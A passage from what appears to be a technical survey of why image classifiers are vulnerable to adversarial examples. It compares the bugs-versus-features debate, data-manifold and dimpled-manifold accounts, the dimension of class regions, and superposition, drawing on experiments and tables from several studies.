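| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns give the test accuracy of a network trained on the perturbed, relabelled images, measured against the real labels and then the shifted ones. Nakkiran's attacks fooled the network they were made for almost every time but rarely transferred to others, and networks trained on them learned almost nothing about the real classes. The scores of 2.5 and 2.8 per cent are below the 10 per cent expected from guessing because these networks had learned the misleading rule that cat shapes mean "deer".

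The second term in the loss may have caused part of this failure by adding faint evidence for the true class, which would strengthen the misleading rule. Crawford and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning labels at random, so that evidence for an image's true class could not help predict its new label. Their network scored 11.3 per cent, barely above guessing, so the attacks contained almost no usable information about their target classes.

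Nakkiran concludes that adversarial examples can be bugs or features, depending on how an attacker finds them. Nakkiran's results with ordinary PGD also support the feature view less than Ilyas and colleagues' results do. Under the L∞ budget, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, so it relied more on visible shapes than on the faint patterns. Whether a network learns mainly from the faint patterns therefore depends on the details of the attack and the training.

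Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples are features. Their main claim is that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would still leave networks open to attack. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since networks learned nothing useful from training on the attacks that didn't transfer.

### Black and white squares

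Nakkiran also constructed a dataset in which every adversarial example must be a bug. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (+1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel. Ten per cent of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier that checks whether the pixels are mostly positive or negative gives the same answer under any L∞ perturbation smaller than 0.9, because no such change can reverse the sign of a pixel.

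Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. After a single pass through the training data, the network was still robust. By the time it matched 99.9 per cent of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 could change its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, it had to give different answers to images that differed only in their noise, which required a function that changes very steeply.

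This is the same kind of failure that Tanay and Griffin produced in a linear classifier, but in a standard deep network. Engstrom and colleagues accept it as a real demonstration of bugs, but point out that the network stays robust if there are no wrong labels or if it does not overfit. In their view, this again shows that the data matter. The example shows that bugs can arise without any non-robust feature, but because CIFAR-10 has few clearly wrong labels, it does not show that they arise this way in photographs.

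### How many ordinary attacks are bugs?

Nakkiran had to design an attack to find bugs, so the result leaves open how often PGD finds them unaided. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by training four more copies of a network from different random weights. They averaged the copies' outputs for the original image and again for the attacked one, then measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

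$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{JS}\left(\bar f(x),\, \bar f(x+\delta)\right)}{\text{typical JS between clean images of the two classes}}$$

A score of 1 means the attack changed the copies' outputs as much as replacing the image with a real one from the target class would. A score near 0 means the attack affected only the network under attack, which Crawford and colleagues take as the sign of a bug. The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that scored below 0.1.

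| L∞ budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Against an ordinary network, most successful attacks exploit bugs at the smallest perturbation budget, but almost none do at the usual budget of 8/255. Exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than reversing a feature, but when the budget allows both, PGD mostly changes features. Adversarial training raises the budget at which attacks shift from bugs to features.

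Small image changes also undo bug-based attacks more easily. Crawford and colleagues altered attacked images with the same kinds of random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes they had used during training. The network still gave the attacker's label to 95.1 per cent of images from ordinary PGD, but to only 3.9 per cent of images from non-transferring attacks. It returned to the correct label on 85.7 per cent of the latter.

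The two weaknesses have different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent. But it left the average L2 change needed to alter the copies' shared features at 0.38, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

The estimate treats transfer as a sign that an attack uses patterns in the data. But given BenShmuel's early alignment of attack directions, a high score could partly reflect a shared training method. A real pattern that only one of the networks learned could also produce a low score. Crawford and colleagues themselves expect bugs and features to lie on a continuous spectrum.

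### A definition that lets in too much

Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous, because it counts any function of the image as a feature, whether or not a network could plausibly learn it. Given a robust feature $f$, one can define another function that equals $f$ on natural images and $-f$ everywhere else. This function is as predictive as $f$ on the data, but a tiny step away from natural images reverses its sign. By this definition, every dataset has non-robust features, even the black and white squares, so we learn nothing about a particular dataset from the fact that it has them.

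In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), Goh describes a more ordinary case with the same problem. A linear feature measures how strongly a pattern $a$ is present in an image. With an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$, its usefulness under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] - \varepsilon \, \frac{\|a\|}{\sigma_a}$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of $a \cdot x$ over the images. A pattern along which images vary widely is hard to reverse, while one along which they barely vary is easy. Suppose that a robust pattern has a usefulness of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 5. At a budget of 0.5, an attack lowers its usefulness only to 0.2.

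Suppose a feature mixes one part of that pattern with nine parts of another that has a standard deviation of 0.05 and predicts nothing. The mixture's usefulness is still about 0.3, because the second pattern barely varies between images. Under attack, its usefulness falls to about −0.6. It therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its useful information comes from the robust pattern and only the useless one makes it fragile.

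Engstrom and colleagues concede this point to Goh and call a more precise definition an important direction for research, but they do not directly answer the charge of vacuity. They argue instead that the relabelling experiment shows more than the definition requires. If networks relied on mixtures like Goh's, an attack would change mainly the useless part. A new network trained on the relabelled images would then learn a pattern that predicts nothing, and would fail on real test images. With fixed relabelling, the new network scored 43.7 per cent on those images. This result answers Goh's example, and the argument now rests more on the experiment than on the definition.

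### Patterns that serve one way of learning

Li and colleagues accept that a new classifier can learn from non-robust features, but they doubt that this makes the features real. They reason that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They rebuilt images from an ordinary classifier, as in the first experiment's control, and trained networks on them without labels in three ways:

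- Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar outputs to altered versions of the same image.
- Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation, using the labels of the rebuilt images, and divided its test accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any learning method was 0.307 with non-robust features and 0.791 with robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with ordinary supervised training, but 0.074 with contrastive learning and 0.141 with diffusion. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that work for one way of learning.

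Attacks showed the same divide, transferring well between three architectures trained as classifiers but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even with the same architecture. If the patterns in the data were the whole explanation, the training method should matter less than it did.

But the test does not show that the patterns are absent or useless. The rebuilt images still look like their starting images, and their labels match only the faint pattern. Training without labels does not particularly favour keeping that pattern, and if the network discards it, the linear classifier must fail. The features do predict the labels of new images, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues mean by useful. Li and colleagues' results do show that the training objective helps determine which faint patterns a network picks up.

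### How strong is the case for features?

At the usual budgets, the evidence favours features as the main mechanism. Networks can learn real classes from wrongly labelled images, which would be hard to explain if the perturbations in those images were accidents. Attacks that are clearly bugs also become rare at those budgets unless an attacker looks for them.

Other observations often cited for the feature view are less decisive. The same attacks could work on different networks because the same task and training method lead the networks to make the same mistakes. Adversarial training may lower clean accuracy because it removes useful features, but any strong restriction on a network could have that effect. Such a restriction might also make the network's gradients easier for people to interpret.

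Nikolaos Tsilivis and Julia Kempe looked for non-robust features without training a network. They used a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two images, which approximates how a very wide network learns. Using only the kernel and the dataset, they extracted features that predicted the labels but meant nothing to people. This supports the idea that such patterns are available before training. However, the kernel only approximates real networks, and a network may not use every available pattern.

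Eric Wallace raised a different doubt about the relabelling experiment. He suggested that the second network simply copies what the first one learned, and showed that networks can learn from wrong labels even without adversarial perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the first network's features pass to the second, and say that this is their own hypothesis. If those features did not predict the labels of real images, a network that copied them would not classify those images accurately.

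Theoretical results lend support to Wallace's doubt. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* studies networks with one hidden layer and training images at right angles to one another. It finds that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes for a new network to learn them. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves a similar result for any distribution of data. This is probably because training builds a network's weights out of its training images, so a perturbation computed from those weights also contains information about the images. If networks can learn from perturbations on any data, then the fact that they can do so on photographs doesn't show that photographs contain an unusual kind of pattern.

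### Where the patterns come from

The account explains why an accurate network would use fragile patterns, but not why photographs contain them. Ilyas and colleagues come closest to an answer in a model where each class follows a normal distribution, with average $\mu$ or $-\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier for such data is

$$\mathrm{sign}\left(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\right)$$

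If the measurements vary independently, the classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their weights are 1 and 40. The classifier is right 98.7 per cent of the time, but a change of 0.125 moves a typical input to the boundary. If the classifier used only the first measurement, moving a typical input to the boundary would take a change of 1, but the classifier would be right 84 per cent of the time.

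In this model, a non-robust feature is a small but very consistent difference between classes. The boundary leans towards the data much as Tanay and Griffin described, but the lean improves the classifier's accuracy and does not come from overfitting. Whether photographs contain many such differences is then a question about image statistics.

Some evidence suggests that non-robust features lie in an image's fine detail. In a response to the original paper, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify images from their high-frequency component alone, which looks meaningless to people. Mouton and colleagues' results on medical images suggest that these features may also depend on the conditions in which the images were made. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean tissue slides from 88.55 to 76.08 per cent, but raised it from 24.89 to 45.78 per cent on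 slides altered by blurring, compression and similar changes. They found the same trade-off on most of their datasets.

The patterns may also be more recognisable to people than they look. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged perturbations computed on several networks and found recognisable shapes, including a frog. These shapes fooled networks more effectively than the rest of the perturbation, even though they covered a smaller area. A single perturbation may therefore look like noise partly because noise specific to one network obscures a pattern that people could recognise.

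The data cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because networks learn more robust features from the same photographs when they are trained adversarially. *Feature Purification* (2020) attributes more of the problem to training. It proves that, under ordinary training, certain ReLU networks learn features that work on new data but are not robust, and that adversarial training purifies these features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another explanation, based on how networks pack features together. Engstrom and colleagues also say they never meant to blame the dataset alone, since some architectures might be unable to learn its fragile patterns.

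## Data manifolds and the size of the region a network assigns to a class

The feature account attributes fragility to something inside photographs, while another group of explanations concerns the rest of image space. Almost every combination of pixel values produces static, which ordinary training never includes.

According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a surface, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper sits in a three-dimensional room, but an ant walking on the paper can move in only two dimensions. A short step along the data manifold turns a photograph into another plausible photograph, while a step off it produces an image that a camera would not record.

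### Attacks on and off the manifold

The simplest explanation of this kind is that a network behaves well on the manifold, where its training images lie, and arbitrarily off it. In 2018, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argued on geometric grounds that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. In the experiments in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, confining attacks to the manifold removed 90 per cent of the errors they caused. The remaining errors tended to lie close to the true border between two classes and resembled ordinary mistakes on difficult images.

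Stutz, Hein and Schiele showed in 2019 that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, and Salvatore and colleagues conclude that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain them. Stutz's group regards the on-manifold cases as generalisation errors, the kind of mistake a network also makes on new test images. Gilmer and colleagues also found nearby on-manifold errors with an attack on concentric spheres that returned every point to its own sphere.

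The lack of training images off the manifold explains why a network can make errors there, but not why those errors begin so close to every photograph.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues try to explain this closeness with the dimpled manifold model. In a simplified picture of the model, all natural images lie on a flat, horizontal sheet halfway up a room, with cats and guacamoles scattered across it. The decision boundary is another nearly horizontal sheet that stays close to the first, rather than the vertical wall one might expect to wind between the two classes. The boundary has shallow dimples that take it just below each cat and just above each guacamole.

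Training would produce this shape in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position, and each misclassified image pulls it closer. Most of these pulls are perpendicular to the sheet of images, so the boundary soon lies almost flat against it. In the slower second phase, the boundary bends into dimples around individual images. Shallow dimples are enough to get the labels right if the network's output changes steeply in the perpendicular direction, so training favours steep slopes. With a steep slope, a tiny perpendicular step also changes the predicted class.

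An attack on a cat picture therefore doesn't head for the real guacamole pictures, which are far away across the sheet. It takes a short step down into a vast region that the network labels guacamole but that contains no pictures of guacamole. That would explain why the perturbation isn't green and mushy. (Part of its noisy look comes from the choice of norm, as Shamir and colleagues point out. An L∞ attack changes background pixels as much as important ones, while an L2 perturbation is concentrated around the object.)

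The model also gives a different explanation for the results of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance $h$ above a guacamole picture. The attack moves the picture up by $2h$, and the experimenter relabels it "cat". A second network trained on the result puts its boundary $h$ below this supposed cat, where the first network's boundary was. The same happens in reverse below each real cat, so the second network classifies real cats correctly. But Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks also move images across the first network's boundary, and networks trained on those images learned almost nothing about the real classes. The model doesn't explain why the two results differ.

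In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples but otherwise changes the boundary little. The perpendicular route to the boundary gets longer, so an attacker has more reason to move along the sheet instead. This would explain why adversarial examples for robust networks begin to resemble the target class.

Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main open problem and hope that the shared image manifold will help explain it. Their picture of the manifold as a sheet in a room makes this look easier than it is, because a sheet has only one perpendicular line, and attacks on any two networks must point one way or the other along that line. The manifold they use for CIFAR-10 has 128 dimensions, which leaves 2,944 perpendicular directions, and nothing in their model implies that two networks would be vulnerable in the same ones.

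### Testing the dimples on real images

The two phases are easy to see in small examples. When Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network on points along a line in a plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions, the boundary first moved close to the data and then formed dimples. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, but it was already small before training.

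They also tested whether attacks are perpendicular to the manifold. They estimated the manifold near an image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to $k$ numbers and then reconstructs it. Varying each number slightly gives the $k$ directions in which the reconstruction can change. They could then split any perturbation into on-manifold and off-manifold parts.

Even a random vector in $n$-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a manifold of much lower dimension $k$. Its total length is about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times the length of its component along the manifold. If a network is roughly linear near the image and its gradient is unrelated to the manifold, an attack confined to the manifold must also be about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long as an unrestricted one. The table compares this factor with both measurements.

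| Dataset | Expected for a random direction | Total length of attack ÷ its on-manifold part | On-manifold attack ÷ unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The attacks point mostly off the data manifold, but so do almost all directions. The attacks are more perpendicular to the manifold than a random direction only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. The measurements therefore support the claim that attacks leave the manifold, but not the stronger claim that training makes a network's output change especially fast in directions perpendicular to it.

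The estimate of the manifold is also rough. For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder learned only from planes and cars, and its reconstructions were an average L2 distance of 7.88 from the originals, far more than the length of the attacks, which was about 0.3. Still, the on-manifold directions correspond to meaningful changes in the image. Attacks confined to them changed a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings, while off-manifold attacks added faint noise around the object.

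### Everything a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues look at the whole region of images that a network assigns to a class, instead of the boundary near each photograph. They define the perceptual manifold of a class $c$ as every input to which the network gives that class with high confidence:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\}$$

The region a network assigns to a class is the set of images that it places in that class with a probability above a threshold $p_0$, usually 0.9. This region lies in a $D$-dimensional space, where $D$ is the number of values in an image. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) studied the effective dimension of such regions. A later hypothesis is that the region has so many dimensions that every image lies close to it, whatever the image shows.

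They sample the region much as PGD attacks an image, but without a perturbation budget:

1. Start from static, with every value chosen at random between 0 and 1.
2. Take a small step along the gradient that raises the probability of class $c$.
3. Return any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat until the probability exceeds $p_0$, and keep the resulting image.

To measure the dimension of a set of samples, they compute how much the samples vary along each independent direction. If these variances are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$, the participation ratio is

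$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The participation ratio equals $D$ if the samples vary equally in all $D$ directions and 1 if they vary in only one. It gives little weight to directions with little variation. For example, ten directions with a variance of 1 and 3,062 with a variance of 0.001 give a ratio of about 17.

Their other measure, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In a space of dimension $d$, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$. At $d = 20$, the second neighbour is typically 3.5 per cent further away than the first, and at $d = 500$ only 0.14 per cent. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so the group treats the estimates for networks as lower limits.

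| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, photographs | Participation ratio, network's region | Nearest-neighbour estimate, photographs | Nearest-neighbour estimate, network's region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 10–11 | about 2,650 | 21–23 | at least 412 |
| CLIP, full-sized images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |
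| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | – | – |

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not put in it.

### CLIP and the gibberish prompt

CLIP has no fixed classes. It turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. The group therefore defined the region for a text as all images with a cosine of at least 0.6. They sampled images from the regions for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a meaningless string of letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The dimensions of these regions were statistically indistinguishable, and every sample looked like static.

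The result shows that CLIP's training on a huge range of captioned images doesn't prevent the problem, and that the measured dimension has little to do with the concept. However, the region is hard to compare with photographs, because the threshold for "a photo of a bedroom" excludes typical photographs of bedrooms. Photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple description of what they show, while white noise scores about 0.25.

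### Eighteen networks

If a high dimension causes fragility, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0 to more than 70 per cent. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce the dimension. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs.

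The dimension also varied between classes within one network. The table shows four of the networks.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratios | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | Static |
| 43.21% | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable |
| 60.04% | 289 (horse) and 307 (dog) among the lowest | Recognisable horse and dog |
| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog) and 140 (horse) among the lowest | Recognisable deer, dog and horse |

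Recognisable pictures appeared only in the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks. Samples from robust networks also had more of the smooth, large-scale structure found in photographs, but the samples' main directions of variation matched those of photographs barely better than chance.

The second row counts against the claim that robustness requires low-dimensional class regions. That network resists attack on more than 40% of test images, yet its region for frogs has almost as many dimensions as the whole space.

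### Why a larger region would be closer

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with distance. They replace the network's region with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at a random point, and estimate its squared distance from a random image:

$$\text{average squared distance} \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + s^2, \qquad s = \max\left(\sqrt{d/6} - R,\; 0\right)$$

The average squared difference between two random images is 1/6 per value, or 512 in total for CIFAR-10. If the ellipsoid is long enough in its $d$ directions, its nearest point matches the random image in those directions, and only the other $D-d$ contribute to the distance. The second term, $s^2$, covers ellipsoids that are too short for this. $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, which the group draws uniformly between 6 and 30.

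For $d = 20$, the first term is $3{,}052/6$, or about 509. The second is zero because $\sqrt{20/6}$ is about 1.8, well below the ellipsoid's radius. A random image is therefore about as far from a 20-dimensional region as it is from another random image.

For $d = 3{,}072$, the first term disappears. The effective radius is about 19.3, so the formula gives $(22.6 - 19.3)^2$, or about 11. But Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 50 at full dimension. The gap arises because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A point $z$, measured from the centre, lies inside an ellipsoid with radii $r_i$ if

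$$\sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{r_i^2} \le 1$$

For a random image, this sum averages 1.38 with a sphere of radius 19.3, but 2.84 with the uneven ellipsoid. An axis with a radius of 6 gets 25 times the weight of one with a radius of 30, so the image extends far beyond the ellipsoid along the short axes, and the long axes can't compensate. The calculated squared distance from the image to the nearest point on the uneven ellipsoid is about 52, which agrees with the reported figure.

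The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, which is 14 times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 0.5. The model also predicts a distance of 21.7 to a region with 250 dimensions, almost as far as the 22.6 it predicts for a region with 20. By this measure, the most robust networks should have nearly eliminated the problem, but they still misclassify more than a quarter of test images under attack.

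On the real networks, samples moved a squared distance of about 600 from their starting noise for the lowest-dimensional regions, and this fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from photographs followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter.

### How the starting noise affects the result

The choice to start from static largely determines the dimension measured for an ordinary network. For $N$ samples of pure static, the participation ratio is about

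$$\frac{1}{1/D + 1/N}$$

With a million samples of 3,072 values, the formula gives 3,063. The starting images would therefore have given the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's figure of about 3,060 before the gradient search. For 150,528 values, the formula gives about 131,000, close to the figures for ResNet-50 and CLIP.

An ordinary network will assign random noise to any class with high confidence after only a tiny change to the image, so the samples remain almost as spread out as the noise they came from. If the search had started from plain colours, which can vary in only three ways, small changes would have given a participation ratio of about 3. Starting from photographs of trucks would have given about 10, since an ordinary network already classifies most of them as trucks with high confidence, so those would need no change. All these images belong to the same region, so the participation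 ratio describes the samples more than the region.

Distance and dimension are not independent measurements, because short moves guarantee a high participation ratio whatever the region's shape. Robust accuracy also depends on how far an image must move before the network's answer changes. The correlations among all three may therefore largely reflect the fact that it takes a larger perturbation to change a robust network's answer.

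The results of long moves do contain some further information. On robust networks, these moves turned varied starting noise into a limited range of patterns, a few of which looked like animals.

The confidence threshold may exaggerate the trend. Ordinary networks often classify test images with at least 95 per cent confidence, but robust ones typically give 60 to 70 per cent even when they are right. A threshold of 90 per cent therefore excludes many photographs that a robust network classifies correctly, and the search has to push its samples to a much higher confidence than the network gives those photographs. The group also added noise or momentum to the search for some networks, mostly robust ones, which could affect the spread of the samples.

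### Dimension, volume and human perception

A region can extend in every dimension of image space and still fill almost none of it. A cube nine tenths as wide as the cube of all images has 3,072 dimensions and a participation ratio of 3,072, but only a tiny share of the volume. The regions for ten classes cannot all fill most of image space, since no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes. Small random changes to a picture of a dog almost never make the network classify it as a cat, so the cat region does not fill most of the space around that picture. A region could instead come close to every image through thin sheets or threads, which can be found by following a gradient but rarely by adding random noise.

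The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because it uses photographs of cats to represent everything that people would accept as a cat. People also recognise cats in drawings, in noisy pictures and in the corner of a screen full of static. A cat stays recognisable when faint noise is added in any direction, so the set of images that people accept has full dimension in the strict sense. The participation ratio of a large collection of cats surrounded by static would also be high. The samples still show a difference between networks and people, since nobody would confidently call static a truck, but the ratio of 3,060 to 10 does not measure its size.

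Even if every image lies close to every class, this doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks could each have a region near a given dog picture that they classify as "cat" without those regions containing the same altered images.

### Changing the geometry directly

A correlation across existing networks cannot show whether a lower dimension causes robustness or whether adversarial training produces both. A better test would change a network's geometry without training it on adversarial examples.

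Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, did something close to this. They trained a network one layer at a time, with a penalty that controls how images spread out inside each layer:

$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right|$$

Here $d_F$ is the total squared distance between the layer's outputs for images of different classes, $d_B$ is the total for images of the same class, and $\alpha$ is a target ratio. The variation in the outputs became concentrated in fewer directions from layer to layer, and the network resisted attack better than an ordinarily trained one. But the main tests used small greyscale images, random noise and the single-step fast gradient sign method. A network can withstand that attack and still fail completely against PGD.

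*On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* finds that aligning a network's gradients with the main directions in which the data vary improves robustness to gradient-based attacks. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) studies datasets in which some classes have very few images. Adversarial training protected these rare classes better when a penalty kept the training attacks close to the manifold of their class. This is a little surprising if the vulnerability lies off the manifold, but attacks too far from it may no longer be useful examples of their class.

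Off-manifold directions may also matter because networks learn too little about them. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* treats them as directions in which images vary only slightly but that still help to separate the classes. Gradient descent learns slowly along such directions. In a linear model with squared loss, each training step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error along a direction of variance $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so a direction with a thousandth of the variance takes about a thousand times as many steps. On this account, some fragility arises because training stops before the network has learned to use these directions properly. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute fragility to networks using faint patterns at all.

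Robust training seems to help mainly off the manifold. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) summarises 2023 results by Srinivas and colleagues, who found off-manifold robustness in networks trained by several robust methods. They also proved that, for the most accurate possible classifier, this robustness is equivalent to having gradients that point along the manifold.

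In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for more natural-looking images on which networks disagree. They used BigGAN, a program that generates pictures from a list of numbers. They varied only 130 numbers, not 150,528 pixel values, so the search stayed among pictures with object-like forms. For each pair of robust ImageNet networks, they looked for a picture that one network would confidently assign to one class and the other network to another, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a share of the 1,008 pictures.

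A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other viewers 85 to 87 per cent of the time. Each of the four networks matched people's choices only 49 to 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten viewers agreed. The way the pictures were designed didn't guarantee this result, because a network with the same category boundaries as people would still have matched them on about 86 per cent of the pictures.

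Seventeen other robust networks, which the search had not used, agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. If robustness brought a network's regions closer to human categories, the more robust of these 17 should have agreed with people more often. Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and agreement with people, but all 17 came from the top of the RobustBench ranking, and a wider range of networks might have shown one.

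## Superposition: interference between features that share dimensions

Another explanation for adversarial examples is that a network's features interfere with each other. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the directions that represent them must overlap. Changing one feature then slightly changes how strongly others seem to be present, and an attacker can add up many of these slight changes.

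### How overlap helps an attacker

A layer's output is a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. Suppose that each feature corresponds to a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in this space, and that the output $h$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its feature. A later layer can read feature $j$ by projecting the output onto $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

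The first term is the true strength of the feature, and the sum is interference from all the others. Interference disappears if the directions are all at right angles to each other, but a layer with $m$ dimensions can have only $m$ such directions. Using more is called superposition. Superposition can work without too much interference because the number of directions that can be almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and because most features are absent from most inputs.

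A layer with 100 dimensions can represent 100 features at right angles to each other. If it also represents a target feature whose direction points equally between all of them, the target's cosine with each is 0.1. An ordinary image that activates two of the 100 features at strength 1 then gives the target a reading of 0.2, even though the target is absent. The network can remove this false reading by subtracting 0.3 and setting negative results to zero.

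An attacker can get past that threshold by raising each of the 100 features by 0.05. The target's reading rises by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, ten times as much as if the attacker had raised only the target by 0.05.

This is Goodfellow's argument about adding up tiny changes, applied to features instead of pixels. The gain again depends on the norm, and the tenfold figure assumes a separate limit on each feature. The 100 changes together have an L2 length of 0.5, and a direct change of that length to the target would also raise it by 0.5. The best mixture of direct and indirect changes with the same total length raises it by 0.71. In general, if $n$ features are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, overlap lets an L2 attack on the features move one of them $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as far. A tenfold gain would take 100 features per dimension, unless the effect builds up over several layers.

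### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition arises in very small networks and linked it to adversarial examples. Their network squeezes a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

In one case, a network had only two dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance. When every input contained all the features, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

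The matrix $W^{\top}W$ shows how each input feature affects each output. Without superposition, its first row would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). When the five features form a regular pentagon, the row is about (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), so an attacker can change the first output through any of the other four inputs.

Elhage and colleagues attacked such networks with perturbations up to a tenth as long as an average input. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The square-root rule suggests why. If overlap lets an attack move a feature $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as far, the squared error on that feature grows by a factor of $n/m$, which is the number of features per dimension. (This ignores the ReLU.)

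More data would not remove this kind of fragility, because even with unlimited examples, the network reconstructs sparse inputs best by using superposition. In Schmidt and colleagues' theory, by contrast, enough examples make a robust classifier learnable.

The group also noted that superposition would explain why robust networks are less accurate, since they would have given up features, and why they are easier to interpret, since the remaining features would overlap less. But the group declined to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. Adversarial training reduced superposition when they briefly tried it, but removing superposition completely took attacks whose length was 80 per cent of the input's.

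### Testing cause and effect in both directions

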